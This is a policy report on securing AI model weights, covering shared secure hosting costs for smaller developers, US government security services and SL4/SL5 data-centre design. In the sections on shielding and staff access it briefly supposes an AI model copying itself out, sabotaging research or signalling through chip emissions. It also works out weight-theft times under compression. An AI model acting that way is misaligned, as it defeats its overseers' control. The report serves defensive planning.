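For a developer that wants to compete at the frontier, chips are by far the larger barrier. By July 2026 the most expensive single training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI data charted in Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took up only 10 to 23 per cent of the three companies' spending on research compute, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. At those shares, a developer whose final run costs $500 million would spend something like $2.2 billion to $5.2 billion on research compute.

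A fixed security cost of $100 million is small next to that. Even if F were $1 billion, it would be less than half of the lower estimate for chips. The gap is also widening quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes plans at the largest laboratories for infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. A company with a few hundred million dollars cannot compete at that scale, even with shared security.

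The answer is different for a developer that doesn't aim for the frontier. In the worked example, the developer with $200 million has $90 million left after paying for security. With hosting it has $140 million left, an increase of more than half, which could decide whether it trains its own models. Its rival with $20 billion has $18.9 billion left, so hosting reduces the ratio between their remaining budgets from 210 to 135 but leaves most of the advantage of size in place.

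The security burden may be heaviest for companies that are good at catching up. In theory, a follower can learn from the leaders' results, skip much of the experimenting and build a similar model for less. Denain and Wu found some support for this at MiniMax, which used a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did. Z.ai did not fit the pattern, however, and they drew no firm conclusion. If followers do save money this way, a company with a small S can build a capable model and still face about the same F as its larger rivals.

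### How the results change with different values of F and v

F depends on which attacker the developer wants to stop. If F were only $20 million, which may be closer to the cost of SL3, the three developers in the worked example would spend 15, 6 and 5.1 per cent of their budgets on security. If the host covered 70 per cent of F, a tenant would save $14 million but spend $20 million to join, so it would be worse off.

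If F is $500 million, as it might be at SL5, the developer with $200 million could not pay for it, even with hosting. After the host took over 70 per cent, the remaining fixed costs and the cost of joining would still come to $170 million. The developer with $2 billion would gain most in practice, because its security share would fall from 30 per cent to 13.5 per cent. The higher the security level, therefore, the larger a company must be for hosting to help it. To keep the smallest developer's security share at 20 per cent, the host must leave it no more than $30 million of fixed cost, including the cost of joining, whatever F is. At an F of $500 million, the host would have to take over at least 94 per cent, which is probably impossible because the developer would still have its own costs for offices, staff and code.

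The fixed cost F may also be larger for large developers. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers remote offices too, so a company with many sites has to pay for the same protection at each one. If the largest developer's fixed cost were ten times higher, at $1 billion, its security share would be 10 per cent instead of 5.5 per cent, while the smallest developer's share would still be 55 per cent.

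The value of v cancels out when two developers face the same v, but hosting may change it. A tenant may have to send researchers to a distant site, wait for the host to approve its code, or work around another tenant's schedule. If this extra friction wastes 5 per cent of the tenant's budget, it outweighs the $50 million net saving for any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year. At 10 per cent, the threshold is $500 million. These percentages include only the friction that hosting adds to the rules a developer would follow in its own secure building. A modest amount is enough to keep larger developers away, and the host would lose the tenants best able to share its costs.

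Regulators could also reduce F directly by requiring less of smaller companies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and warned that overly strict rules could create barriers for small firms. It recommends proportionality, which means fitting the requirements to each company's level of risk and its capacity to comply. F can safely fall for a small company with a harmless model, because its risk and capacity are both low. If a small company has a dangerous model, relaxing the requirements because it has little capacity makes the model easier to steal. This is the case where a host or a direct subsidy is worth its cost.

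## Choosing security services that need no shared building

A shared building starts to save money at around eight tenants, and the United States may not have eight suitable developers. Services provided to a company in its own offices have no such threshold. A government can test the defences of two developers this year and add a third next year, and the agencies that would do this already do much of the same work for other industries.

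The fullest study of these services is a 2025 RAND report. Mitch and colleagues examined US security regimes in other industries, from nuclear reactors to payment cards. They count seven regimes but list eight. Between January and March 2025 they interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry. They also compared 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five existing security standards.

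Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to raise security at AI companies. Congress could require it by law, federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that fall short, the industry could certify its own members, or the government could offer help. They expect an offer of help to burden the industry least but also achieve the least security, because only willing companies would take part. The older regimes left gaps wherever leadership, requirements, checks or enforcement were weak, and an offer of help has no enforcement.

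That is a serious weakness if the company doesn't want protection, but a lesser one if a small developer wants protection and can't pay for it. Services can also make a legal requirement easier to bear. In RAND's sketch of such a law, government teams could test developers' defences, and total fines could not exceed a fixed share of revenue, such as 2 per cent.

The services differ a good deal in what a small firm needs before it can use them.

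| Service | Who could supply it | What a small firm needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attack testing | National Security Agency (NSA), through a commercial supplier | Eligibility, and someone to repair what the test finds |
| Attack testing by expert teams | NSA, the armed services, or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | A security team, and an agreement on what the testers may touch and report |
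| Threat intelligence | NSA, CISA, FBI | Someone with time to act on it |
| Security clearances | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Staff who are US citizens, and access to a room approved for secrets |
| Staff vetting without a clearance | DCSA, or the homeland security or justice department | A list of names, once the government has legal authority for the checks |
| Security standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | An engineer who can apply them |
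| Hardened or verified software | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with NSA | Engineers to replace the old code |

### NSA's free services for defence contractors

NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, already gives free security services to companies that supply the Pentagon. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* (DIB stands for defence industrial base, meaning those suppliers) lists four:

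- A web filter stops a company's computers from connecting to sites that NSA or its partners know to be malicious.
- A search finds every company machine that is visible from the internet and ranks its weaknesses by urgency.
- A private channel lets the company's analysts exchange unpublished warnings with NSA's.
- Automated software attacks the company's internal network, sometimes in the role of a dishonest employee, and repeats the attack after each repair to check that it worked.

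To join, a company needs a current Pentagon contract or access to unpublished defence information, and it signs a simple form. NSA says the process takes less than 30 minutes in some cases. A company with no security staff can still use the web filter, because a commercial provider sets it up. Members don't have to report incidents to NSA, although their contracts may require them to report elsewhere.

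A developer that sells only to the public does not qualify. Subcontractors do, so a developer could qualify by taking on a small piece of Pentagon work, but it would also take on the security duties that come with the contract. Changing the eligibility rule would be simpler, and it may be the cheapest improvement the US government could make.

The automated attack testing has the clearest results. Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA's Free Cyber Services Program* reported that Bailey Bickley, who runs the contractor programme, presented them at a security conference in August 2025. According to Defense One (2025), the tests covered some 200 companies and found over 50,000 vulnerabilities, more than 70 per cent of which the companies soon dealt with. SC Media's *Free NSA cyber services program expands* reports that the testing took 20,000 hours and that NSA was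 extending it to 1,000 organisations. That averages about 100 hours of testing and 250 vulnerabilities for each of the first companies, with perhaps 70 each still open afterwards.

NSA's secret knowledge accounts for a small share of what its web filter blocks. By November 2024 the filter had blocked four billion instances of malicious or suspicious activity, according to NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024). Just over 140 million of those blocks, about 3.5 per cent, came from indicators that NSA supplied. The rest presumably came from lists that a company could buy. NSA's share may still be the most valuable, since state hackers are rarer than ordinary criminals and do more damage.

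Blocked connections and repaired flaws do not show that thefts were prevented. The best evidence of prevention is NSA's statement that its intelligence exchange has exposed and ended live attacks by foreign states on its customers, but NSA is describing its own programme and does not say how many cases there were. The services target the most common methods that states use, so they would probably help a developer reach SL3 but not SL4 or SL5.

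Enrolment has been disappointing. NSA opened the centre that runs these services in 2020 and had signed up more than 1,000 industry partners by May 2024. The Pentagon has more than 100,000 suppliers, by NSA's count, so about 1 per cent had joined after four years, even though the services were free. Bickley attributed this to small companies often thinking their work is not important enough to attract an attacker. There are few enough AI developers that an official could telephone each one, which would remove much of this problem.

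### Attack testing by expert teams

Automated testing finds known weaknesses, but a red team, a group of specialists who act like real attackers, looks for unknown ones. Mitch and colleagues see several advantages in government red teams. Some draw on classified reports about how Russian and Chinese hackers work, and they have experience with the isolated networks that hold government secrets. They can also spend longer on a test. CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, once spent eight months attacking a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

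In a 2025 proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, Nevo went further, calling for NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. The testers would exploit undisclosed software flaws, break into buildings, deceive employees and use employees' real credentials, and companies would have to fix critical findings quickly. But if a realistic campaign takes eight months, four a year would have to overlap or be much narrower. A company of 200 people could not keep up with the repairs, so one thorough test a year, with help fixing the problems found, would probably do more good.

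Companies may not want to let testers in. Mitch and colleagues expect them to worry about trade secrets, customers' privacy and the possibility that an exposed weakness will bring more government scrutiny. The researchers suggest starting with a purple team, in which the attackers work alongside the company's own defenders and show them each step. This test is less realistic because real attackers give no warning. It is probably still the better starting point for a small developer, since the company's few defenders learn how to spot the attack as it happens.

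Skilled testers are the main constraint. Government red teams were already struggling to recruit and keep staff when CISA lost some of its testers to federal cuts in early 2025. Horizon, which places technology experts in federal offices, says in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that by June 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director. A programme that promises expert testing should budget for new testers, or it will take existing ones away from testing power stations and federal agencies.

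### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking and how. Mitch and colleagues divide it into three levels:

- **Strategic** intelligence covers whether a state is trying to steal AI models and how hard. Executives use it to decide how much to spend.
- **Operational** intelligence describes the methods of a particular group or campaign, which helps security managers choose defences.
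- **Tactical** intelligence consists of details such as the internet addresses that attackers are using today. Security staff can block these at once.

A small developer may gain most from strategic intelligence, because its chief executive can use it after a meeting, without analysts. A company that doesn't know whether a foreign state wants its model has to guess whether to pay for SL3 or SL5. However, one industry interviewee told RAND that the government mostly shares tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and shares too little that would help executives make decisions.

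The RAND study also reports that government efforts to share intelligence often fall short, and that the information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. The evidence is thin. Mitch and colleagues cite one interview, a 2015 congressional research paper, and a 2019 survey of organisations that use threat intelligence, in which only 15 to 18 per cent named a government programme as their main source. The survey result is consistent with the complaint but doesn't prove it, since a warning can be valuable even if it comes from a secondary source.

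The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center also runs a threat-sharing programme for contractors. ExecutiveGov reported in May 2026 that up to 95 per cent of the programme's threat data does not appear in commercial sources. This is encouraging, but new information can still be useless to the recipient. Mitch and colleagues point out that extra information can even do harm if a security team has more than it can read and misses the item that matters.

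RAND's example of how sharing should work begins with an intelligence agency that notices a campaign of deceptive emails aimed at AI laboratories:

1. The agency writes a tearline, a version of the secret report with the sensitive sources left out.
2. A single lead agency sends the tearline to every laboratory's security team.
3. Each team searches its own systems for the signs described and reports back, even if it finds nothing.
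4. The lead agency removes the companies' names and passes the results to the intelligence agency.
5. The companies that found something receive more detail.

This design suits a small company because each message calls for one specific search. The replies would also help the government see which laboratories the attackers had chosen, for example if ten reported finding nothing and two reported a match.

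### Clearances and staff vetting

A security clearance lets a person read secret material. Nevo and Anthropic both want faster clearances for key people in the AI industry. Clearances are the hardest service for a small firm to use, because the holder must be a US citizen and needs a room approved for secret material, and DCSA, the Pentagon agency that runs the investigations, already has a backlog. DCSA also oversees how contractors handle secrets on an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of US classified contracts, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

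Someone with a clearance may also be unable to act on what they learn. Suppose a developer's head of security learns in a secret briefing that a brand of network equipment has a hidden flaw. The engineers who could replace the equipment have no clearance, so the head of security isn't allowed to tell them why they should. Large companies such as Google already handle classified data and have enough cleared staff to use it. For a small developer, two or three clearances and a borrowed government room would probably be enough, provided that most warnings arrive as tearlines (versions cleared for wider sharing).

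A government can vet a company's staff without giving them any secrets, so it can offer vetting as a separate service. Mitch and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. DCSA could run parts of its normal investigation, such as the search for links to foreign intelligence services, and tell the company what it found. This could cover foreign nationals, but it would need new legal authority. More simply, a company could submit the names of applicants for sensitive jobs, and an agency would answer pass or fail. This suits a small firm better, since nobody there has to interpret an investigator's report.

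American port workers already go through checks of this kind, and chemical plant staff did until recently. The chemical programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who were seeking access. That is few for a national programme, but screening also deters an unknown number of people who expect to fail.

Vetting has drawbacks for AI companies. Many of their best researchers were born abroad, and an innocent person could lose a job over a false match in a government database. In a team of a dozen, losing one researcher that way could delay the whole model. Screening for spies and terrorists also misses employees who are careless or who sell secrets for money. Employment law also restricts vetting. California, for example, forbids employers to ask about criminal history in an initial job application. Nevo suggests legal exceptions like those that US nuclear regulators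 already have. These problems matter less when fewer jobs need vetting, and a small developer may have only a few dozen people who could access the weights.

### Security standards

A standard saves each company from having to work out for itself what good protection means. When Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's 126 measures with existing standards, including NIST's general catalogue and the rules for payment cards, they found that several had no detailed standard behind them. The gaps include:

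- limits on how much data a system can send out;
- monitoring of who interacts with the weights;
- repeated attempts by the company's own testers to steal the weights;
- vetting of investors;
- four independent layers of defence.

Most of the measures on this list are especially important for protecting model weights, and a small developer would find them the hardest to design alone. Many have no standard because the techniques are new, so RAND recommends starting with pilot projects, for example to find out how tightly a laboratory can limit outgoing data before ordinary work suffers.

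Standards cost little to produce and carry little risk, but NIST works slowly and consults widely, and an AI developer's systems may change before it finishes. NIST has begun to publish early drafts to save time, though an early draft can entrench a poor method before anyone finds a better one. For smaller developers, a rough draft this year is probably more useful than a polished standard in three years, as long as NIST labels it as a draft.

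### Hardened and verified software for everyone

Developers of every size build on much of the same free software, so a flaw in a popular package exposes all of them. If a government pays to fix the flaw once, every user benefits. Nevo proposed that NSA and CISA develop better ways to audit the software AI companies depend on, and that DARPA expand its work on rewriting software automatically, including a programme that translates old code into a safer programming language.

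Nevo also asked DARPA for a formal verification programme devoted to frontier AI systems. Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs and can miss the one an attacker finds. Formal verification produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program obeys a written rule for every input the proof covers. Nevo wanted methods that organisations without specialists could use, which matters most for small developers.

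The best target for a formal proof would be a small piece of code that every developer needs and that rarely changes, such as the gateway that lets staff query a model without reading its weights. A proof could show that no sequence of requests can make the gateway exceed its hourly limit on outgoing data. Training code is a poor target because researchers change it daily, and each change can break the proof. A proof can't help if the rule being proved is wrong, or if an attacker bypasses the gateway by bribing someone with a key to the server room.

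Because the results are free to everyone, no official has to decide who deserves them. But Chinese laboratories could also use the code, and American intelligence services might find foreign systems harder to enter. The United States probably still gains, since its companies own the most capable models and have the most to lose. Developers have to install the new code, and a small team may put that off for months. Paying for a few engineers to help with the switch would cost little compared with the software itself.

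### What federal agencies offer AI developers now

NSA launched its AI Security Center in 2023 and has since renamed it. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the centre's purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors, so a developer with no defence work falls outside its stated scope. A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, widened that scope. Horizon reports that the memorandum directs the centre to build partnerships with willing companies to protect frontier technology, including against distillation. The work could include joint attack tests, help with staff vetting, shared security research and stronger protection for data centres.

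These are most of the services a smaller developer would want. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to set up such partnerships. The deadline fell in early October 2026. The memorandum lets the agencies decide which companies to approach, and a "willing" company could as easily be a start-up as OpenAI.

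The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, mostly tests AI models and writes guidance. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes how CAISI scientists found security problems in the two companies' systems, which the companies then improved. In October 2026 the centre joined NSA, CISA and others in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI system under test does something its operators did not intend, such as breaking into another system. NSA (2026) recommends the practices to all organisations that use advanced AI, and small developers can use them free of charge.

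Congress may give the Commerce centre a firmer footing. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of 2 June by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would establish it in law. Its duties would include:

- voluntary standards against threats such as model tampering and theft;
- published tools to help anyone who runs AI training systems to find and fix weaknesses;
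- a blue team, meaning specialists who help to defend systems.

Other parts of the draft would support maintainers of critical open-source software and order a report on the security of model weights and data centres. The draft would also renew the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, whose legal protection for companies that share threat information was due to expire in September 2025. These provisions would help small developers, but the blue team could help them most, though only if it has enough people to visit companies beyond the largest few.

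### How shared services go wrong

RAND's interviewees complained that the number of agencies offering help was confusing. Horizon's June 2026 guide uses eleven headings to cover the parts of the US government that work on AI security. One is the Treasury, which had little to do with AI policy six months earlier and now leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws. Even defence contractors, who have the best services, have several places to go for help. Besides NSA's programme, the DOD Cyber Crime Center's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2026) offers to find flaws in their public websites. The government has so many schemes for small companies that NIST's *Small Business Cybersecurity Support Programs Finder* (2019) exists to help people search for them.

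This failure is visible when companies receive the same warning from three agencies, or report an intrusion to the wrong agency and hear nothing back. A programme can measure it by recording how long developers wait for a useful answer to a question. RAND recommends a single lead agency. Mitch and colleagues think that NSA or CISA may suit intelligence work better than the Commerce centre. NSA has the secret information and the skills, but it also reviews unreleased models and sometimes delays their release, which could make developers reluctant to work with it. The best compromise may be a civilian agency that deals with developers and passes the technical work to NSA.

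The share of warnings that lead a company to change something, such as replacing a device or closing an account, is a better measure of classified briefings than the number given. If cleared staff attend briefings for a year and that share stays close to zero, the information is probably too general or too secret to use. The agency should then write more tearlines, which are less classified summaries that can be shared more widely, before it issues more clearances.

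**Government help may reach only the largest laboratories.** The two companies in the Commerce centre's 2025 announcement were OpenAI and Anthropic. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes months of private contact over advances in code-breaking between NSA and Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. It also calls NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the top models. NSA's time is therefore scarce, and giving the most capable models priority makes sense. But Nevo's plan would also send the new auditing methods to frontier companies and the largest cloud providers, which can already afford good auditors.

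If the agency publishes a list of the companies it serves, this failure is easy to see. If the names are too sensitive, it can publish the number of companies in each size band and the hours of testing each band received. The House draft separates frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue from large ones with more than $500 million, and an agency could reserve some of its testing hours for companies below $500 million. It should still check what each company's model can do, because a small developer with a harmless model needs the free software and the standards but not testing by government hackers.

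## Specifying a shared facility that can resist state attackers

Free testing and warnings would probably bring a developer to about SL3. Holding off a state hacking group at SL4 or SL5 requires a facility designed for that purpose. In 2025 Nevo knew of no facility that could stop a top-priority state operation while still allowing full use of frontier AI systems.

### The three main designs

Nevo proposes a three-stage building programme. First, CAISI, the Pentagon and the Energy Department would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including what legal powers it would need. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would then pay for small pilot sites that run finished models but do no large-scale training. These would test equipment, train staff, do sensitive work for government clients and take in any model found after training to need such protection. Full-scale, government-owned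 sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The proposal is clear about which agency does what, but it contains little engineering detail.

RAND added more engineering detail in August 2026 with its design for a secure inference data centre, an SL5 site that only runs finished models. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts, connects them with one-way links, and formally verifies the rules for moving data between them. Engineers would work from the written concept down to the circuits, leaving out every feature the site doesn't need. RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototypes now.

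The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also covers training. It adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security measures, and the first version includes only requirements that take years to prepare, such as secure construction, chip features and staff vetting. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a laboratory could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The three proposals are compatible. Nevo's plan covers who builds and in what order, RAND's design would suit the pilot stage, and the draft standard is the closest to a specification for the large sites. None of them is an official standard. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for AI data centres for a workshop in July 2026. A host that orders a building now will have to work from drafts and leave space for later changes.

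### The site and the building

Thiergart and colleagues start from the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier that muffles speech and has no windows. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them, and they leave wireless devices outside. The US rules require guards to answer an alarm within five minutes if secret material is lying in the open, or fifteen if it is locked away. Model weights can't be locked in a safe while they are in use, so the five-minute limit presumably applies, and the host needs guards nearby day and night.

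Computers also leak information through radio waves and changes in power use. IAPS thinks today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against attackers who measure these signals, and outside researchers can't easily check because the designs are secret. The SL5 draft requires a shielded building with its own power filtering. Racks that process the protected weights must also be in metal enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. One speculative reason for the enclosures is that an advanced AI model might vary its chips' emissions to send messages out. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether racks need the full 100 decibels. Distance also weakens signals, so a site surrounded by plenty of empty land may need less shielding.

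The host also has to choose a country. The United States is the obvious choice for a US programme, but power is scarce there and developers are building many data centres abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recommends deciding which assets and workloads may go to which jurisdictions, and on what conditions. For a shared site, a sensible division would be to keep the weights in the United States and consider foreign sites only for work that doesn't use them.

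### Chips, cables and power equipment

An attacker who can't enter the building may be able to tamper with equipment before the host installs it. IAPS lists computing hardware, cables, cooling and power systems as possible targets. Many of these parts come from China. Nevo wants the Commerce Department to trace each component's route from factory to installation, and suggests lists of trusted suppliers and a national reserve of critical parts. A reserve would also help with repairs. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that deliveries of Chinese-made generators and transformers may slow as competition over AI intensifies.

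Replacing every Chinese part would take too long. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so other defences had to compensate. The SL5 draft relies partly on inspection. Before accepting a delivery, the host tests a sample of the AI chips to confirm that they refuse unsigned software and block the rest of the server from accessing their memory. The host also examines critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests.

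Random sampling is better at catching widespread faults than a few targeted ones. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 servers in a delivery of 5,000 and the host inspects 250 at random. The chance that it misses all 10 is about 60 per cent. The host should therefore assume that some hardware is compromised and make sure that a compromised server can do little by itself.

The most dangerous component to lose control of may be the management controller, a small processor in each server that lets administrators restart the server and change its lowest-level software remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, warn that malicious code at this level can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. The controllers share a separate network, so an intruder there may be able to reach every machine. The Foundation for American Innovation's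 *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends treating this network as the most sensitive on the site.

### Separate networks and one-way links

The SL5 draft puts the model weights in strictly controlled zones called Weight Enclaves, inside the researchers' larger isolated network. Each enclave stays within one building.

The outer network can extend to other sites only through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Cables that carry enclave traffic between secure buildings run through hardened, alarmed conduits even though the data is encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether even these protections are enough against a state over long distances. A smaller developer can avoid the problem if its whole training run fits in one building.

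RAND's design uses data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A simple version has a transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. An attacker who takes over the receiving computer can't send stolen data back over that link, because software can't override the physical limit. But the sender never learns whether a message arrived, so the system has to send extra copies or error-correcting data.

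Diodes suit jobs in which nearly all data flows one way, such as loading training data. A service that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so it would use one diode for questions and another for answers. The weights could then leak through the outgoing diode, so the host has to limit how much data can pass through it.

### How much data may leave

A model's weights are much larger than the text it produces, so a host can set a limit that lets the answers out and holds the weights back. The time needed to steal a model is at least

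**time = size of the weights / rate of outgoing data**

Stealing 2 terabytes of weights through a link capped at 1 megabyte a second would take about 23 days. The thief would have to use the whole link throughout, which gives the host a good chance of noticing. The SL5 draft requires hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software undetected.

The 23-day figure is for stealing the file uncompressed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could probably shrink weights to about one bit per parameter, partly because further training can repair the damage. If the original uses 16 bits per parameter, the file shrinks from 2 terabytes to 125 gigabytes and can be stolen in 35 hours. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also finds that compression makes theft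 faster, and recommends strict limits on uploads and on transfers inside the facility.

The host should therefore start from the compressed size and how long it wants to hold out. To keep 125 gigabytes inside for a year, it has to set the cap at about 4 kilobytes a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) takes up at most about 17 bits, so the link could carry nearly 1,900 tokens a second. That is enough for more than 300 people reading without a pause, but far too little for a company that runs hundreds of AI agents and wants all their output outside.

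Smaller developers may need stricter caps than large ones because their models are probably smaller. At 1 megabyte a second, copying out a 100-gigabyte model would take 28 hours, or under two hours after the same compression. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the weights are much larger than the output the tenant needs, and that otherwise the site needs different controls.

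A tenant can make a tight cap easier to work under in several ways. The SL5 draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, sending summaries instead of raw results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Rinberg and colleagues found that asking a model for a shorter version of its answer and then compressing it reduced the answer to about 3 per cent of its original size. A host could then lower a cap from 1 megabyte a second to 30 kilobytes a second and still deliver about as many answers. Stealing the 2-terabyte model in compressed form would take about seven weeks instead of 35 hours.

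Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method. A weak model outside the site drafts an answer and puts ten yes-or-no questions to a strong model inside, so only ten bits have to leave the site. On easier benchmarks, the weak model then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that only stronger models had solved before. But it did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, which means much of the gain came from the extra thinking. A host shouldn't plan its capacity around this method yet.

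Caps on outbound data are already in use, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic as an example. The paper also recommends letting a message out only if it matches a request that came in. A cap has to cover every outbound connection, including those on the management network. It doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a memory card, which can hold 2 terabytes and is smaller than a fingernail.

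### Who may enter and who may act

The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels by how close each comes to the weights and critical systems. The company rechecks people at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13 months. Only people at the highest level may enter secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them from the highest level.

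A shared site has to decide whose employees may enter. Nevo would admit only vetted people needed to run the facility, which would keep out most of a tenant's researchers. That is workable if researchers use terminals elsewhere on the isolated network. For work on a tenant's own racks, the two-person rule could pair a host technician with a tenant employee so that neither organisation could act alone. The tenant would then need staff near the site around the clock.

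The draft leaves open how to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard and how far California and Illinois law permits the monitoring it requires. Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models as possible insiders, since a model might try to copy itself out or sabotage research. They leave specific defences to a later version, but the cap on outgoing data works the same way against a person or a model.

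### Why training is harder to protect than running a finished model

In 2025 Thiergart thought it an open question whether an SL5 site could run models for users. RAND's design partly resolves this, because it allows a site to do so for a few purposes if the software stays fixed. Training can't meet that condition, because its code changes daily and each change can invalidate a formal proof. Specialists would have to keep checking new code, which would either slow the research or make the checks less thorough.

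Researchers training a model also need to see more than users of a finished model, who need only its outputs. The researchers may have to examine the weights themselves or large logs to learn why the model has stopped improving or why one group of chips keeps producing errors. Each request for more detail puts pressure on the host to raise the cap or let another person in.

Larger facilities are harder to secure. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failure can halt a training run lasting several weeks. Technicians therefore go in and out with replacement parts, any of which could have been tampered with.

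To recover from failures, a training run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current model. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that these copies are portable and that existing security standards don't protect them adequately. A run that saved one every hour for ninety days would write 2,160 checkpoints, though it would normally delete most of them. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique in which the surviving machines recompute only the work lost in a failure, which might let a secure site save fewer checkpoints.

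Traffic between the chips is too heavy for the monitoring tools that ordinary companies use. If the host does suspect an intrusion, halting 5,000 chips for three days to investigate wastes $720,000 at $2 an hour per chip, so a tenant will be tempted to carry on and investigate later. The contract should settle who can order a halt and who pays for the lost time.

To reach SL5 soon, a programme should begin with finished models, as Nevo proposes. Such a pilot would still help a smaller developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model after training and has nowhere safe to keep it. SL4 is a more realistic first target for training, but the host can build the shielding and cable routes for SL5 at the start, since those are the hardest parts to add later.

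### Keeping competing tenants apart

The Foundation for American Innovation's analysis covers only data centres with a single tenant and a single owner. Guo and Tomlinson consider shared sites and list several threats to them. One tenant's data may remain in a chip's memory when the next tenant starts work. A tenant may also infer secrets from signals on shared equipment, slow its neighbours down by overusing a common resource, or attack them through the power and cooling. Users, model owners and the operator also distrust one another, because users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and the operator has to guard against both users and model owners.

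Commercial clouds accept some of this risk because sharing chips saves money. A site built against state attackers should give each tenant whole racks for its whole stay, and wipe or destroy the storage afterwards. Each tenant should also have separate storage, management networks and outgoing links. If eight tenants shared one exit capped at 8 megabytes a second, an attacker who controlled that exit could use the entire allowance on a single victim and take the uncompressed 2-terabyte model in under three days. With a separate link capped at 1 megabyte a second for each tenant, the theft would take 23 days.

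| Design | What it offers competing tenants | What they would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nevo's government-owned sites | An owner that doesn't sell AI models | Whether each tenant gets its own hall; which staff may enter; who sees the results of attack tests |
| RAND's secure inference data centre | Strict partitions and one-way links, which could also separate tenants | Who approves changes to the software if tenants share it, and who pays for repeating the proofs |
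| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | A separate enclave for each tenant's weights | Whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings; how to isolate shared power and cooling; who certifies the site |

The choice between separate racks, rooms and buildings for each tenant matters most for cost. Separate racks are cheap, but technicians for one tenant work within reach of another's machines. Giving each tenant a building is close to running several sites, so the host loses much of the saving from sharing. Separate rooms inside one guarded perimeter are probably the best compromise, though they would still raise the host's cost per tenant, and so the number of tenants the site needs to break even.

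Even if tenants have separate rooms, a shared power meter could reveal when a rival begins a large training run and how long it lasts. The host can withhold the readings from tenants, but its staff will still see them. A corrupt employee of the host may also have access to every tenant, a risk that developers in separate buildings don't face. The host should therefore assign each technician to a single tenant wherever it has enough technicians.

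### Signs that a facility is secure only on paper

A facility can meet a security standard and still be easy to steal from. The SL5 draft, for example, lets each organisation set its own limit on outgoing data, so a host could install the required hardware but choose a limit high enough for a model to be stolen over a weekend. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its site, though it questions whether that gives any real assurance. At a government site, the certifier should be an agency that doesn't run the facility and isn't harmed by delays in opening it.

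Nevo's list of attack methods includes a category for bypassing the main security system. Its three entries are wrongly applied security rules, extra copies with weaker protection, and alternative ways to log in. All three tend to appear after a site opens, when people under deadlines look for ways around the rules.

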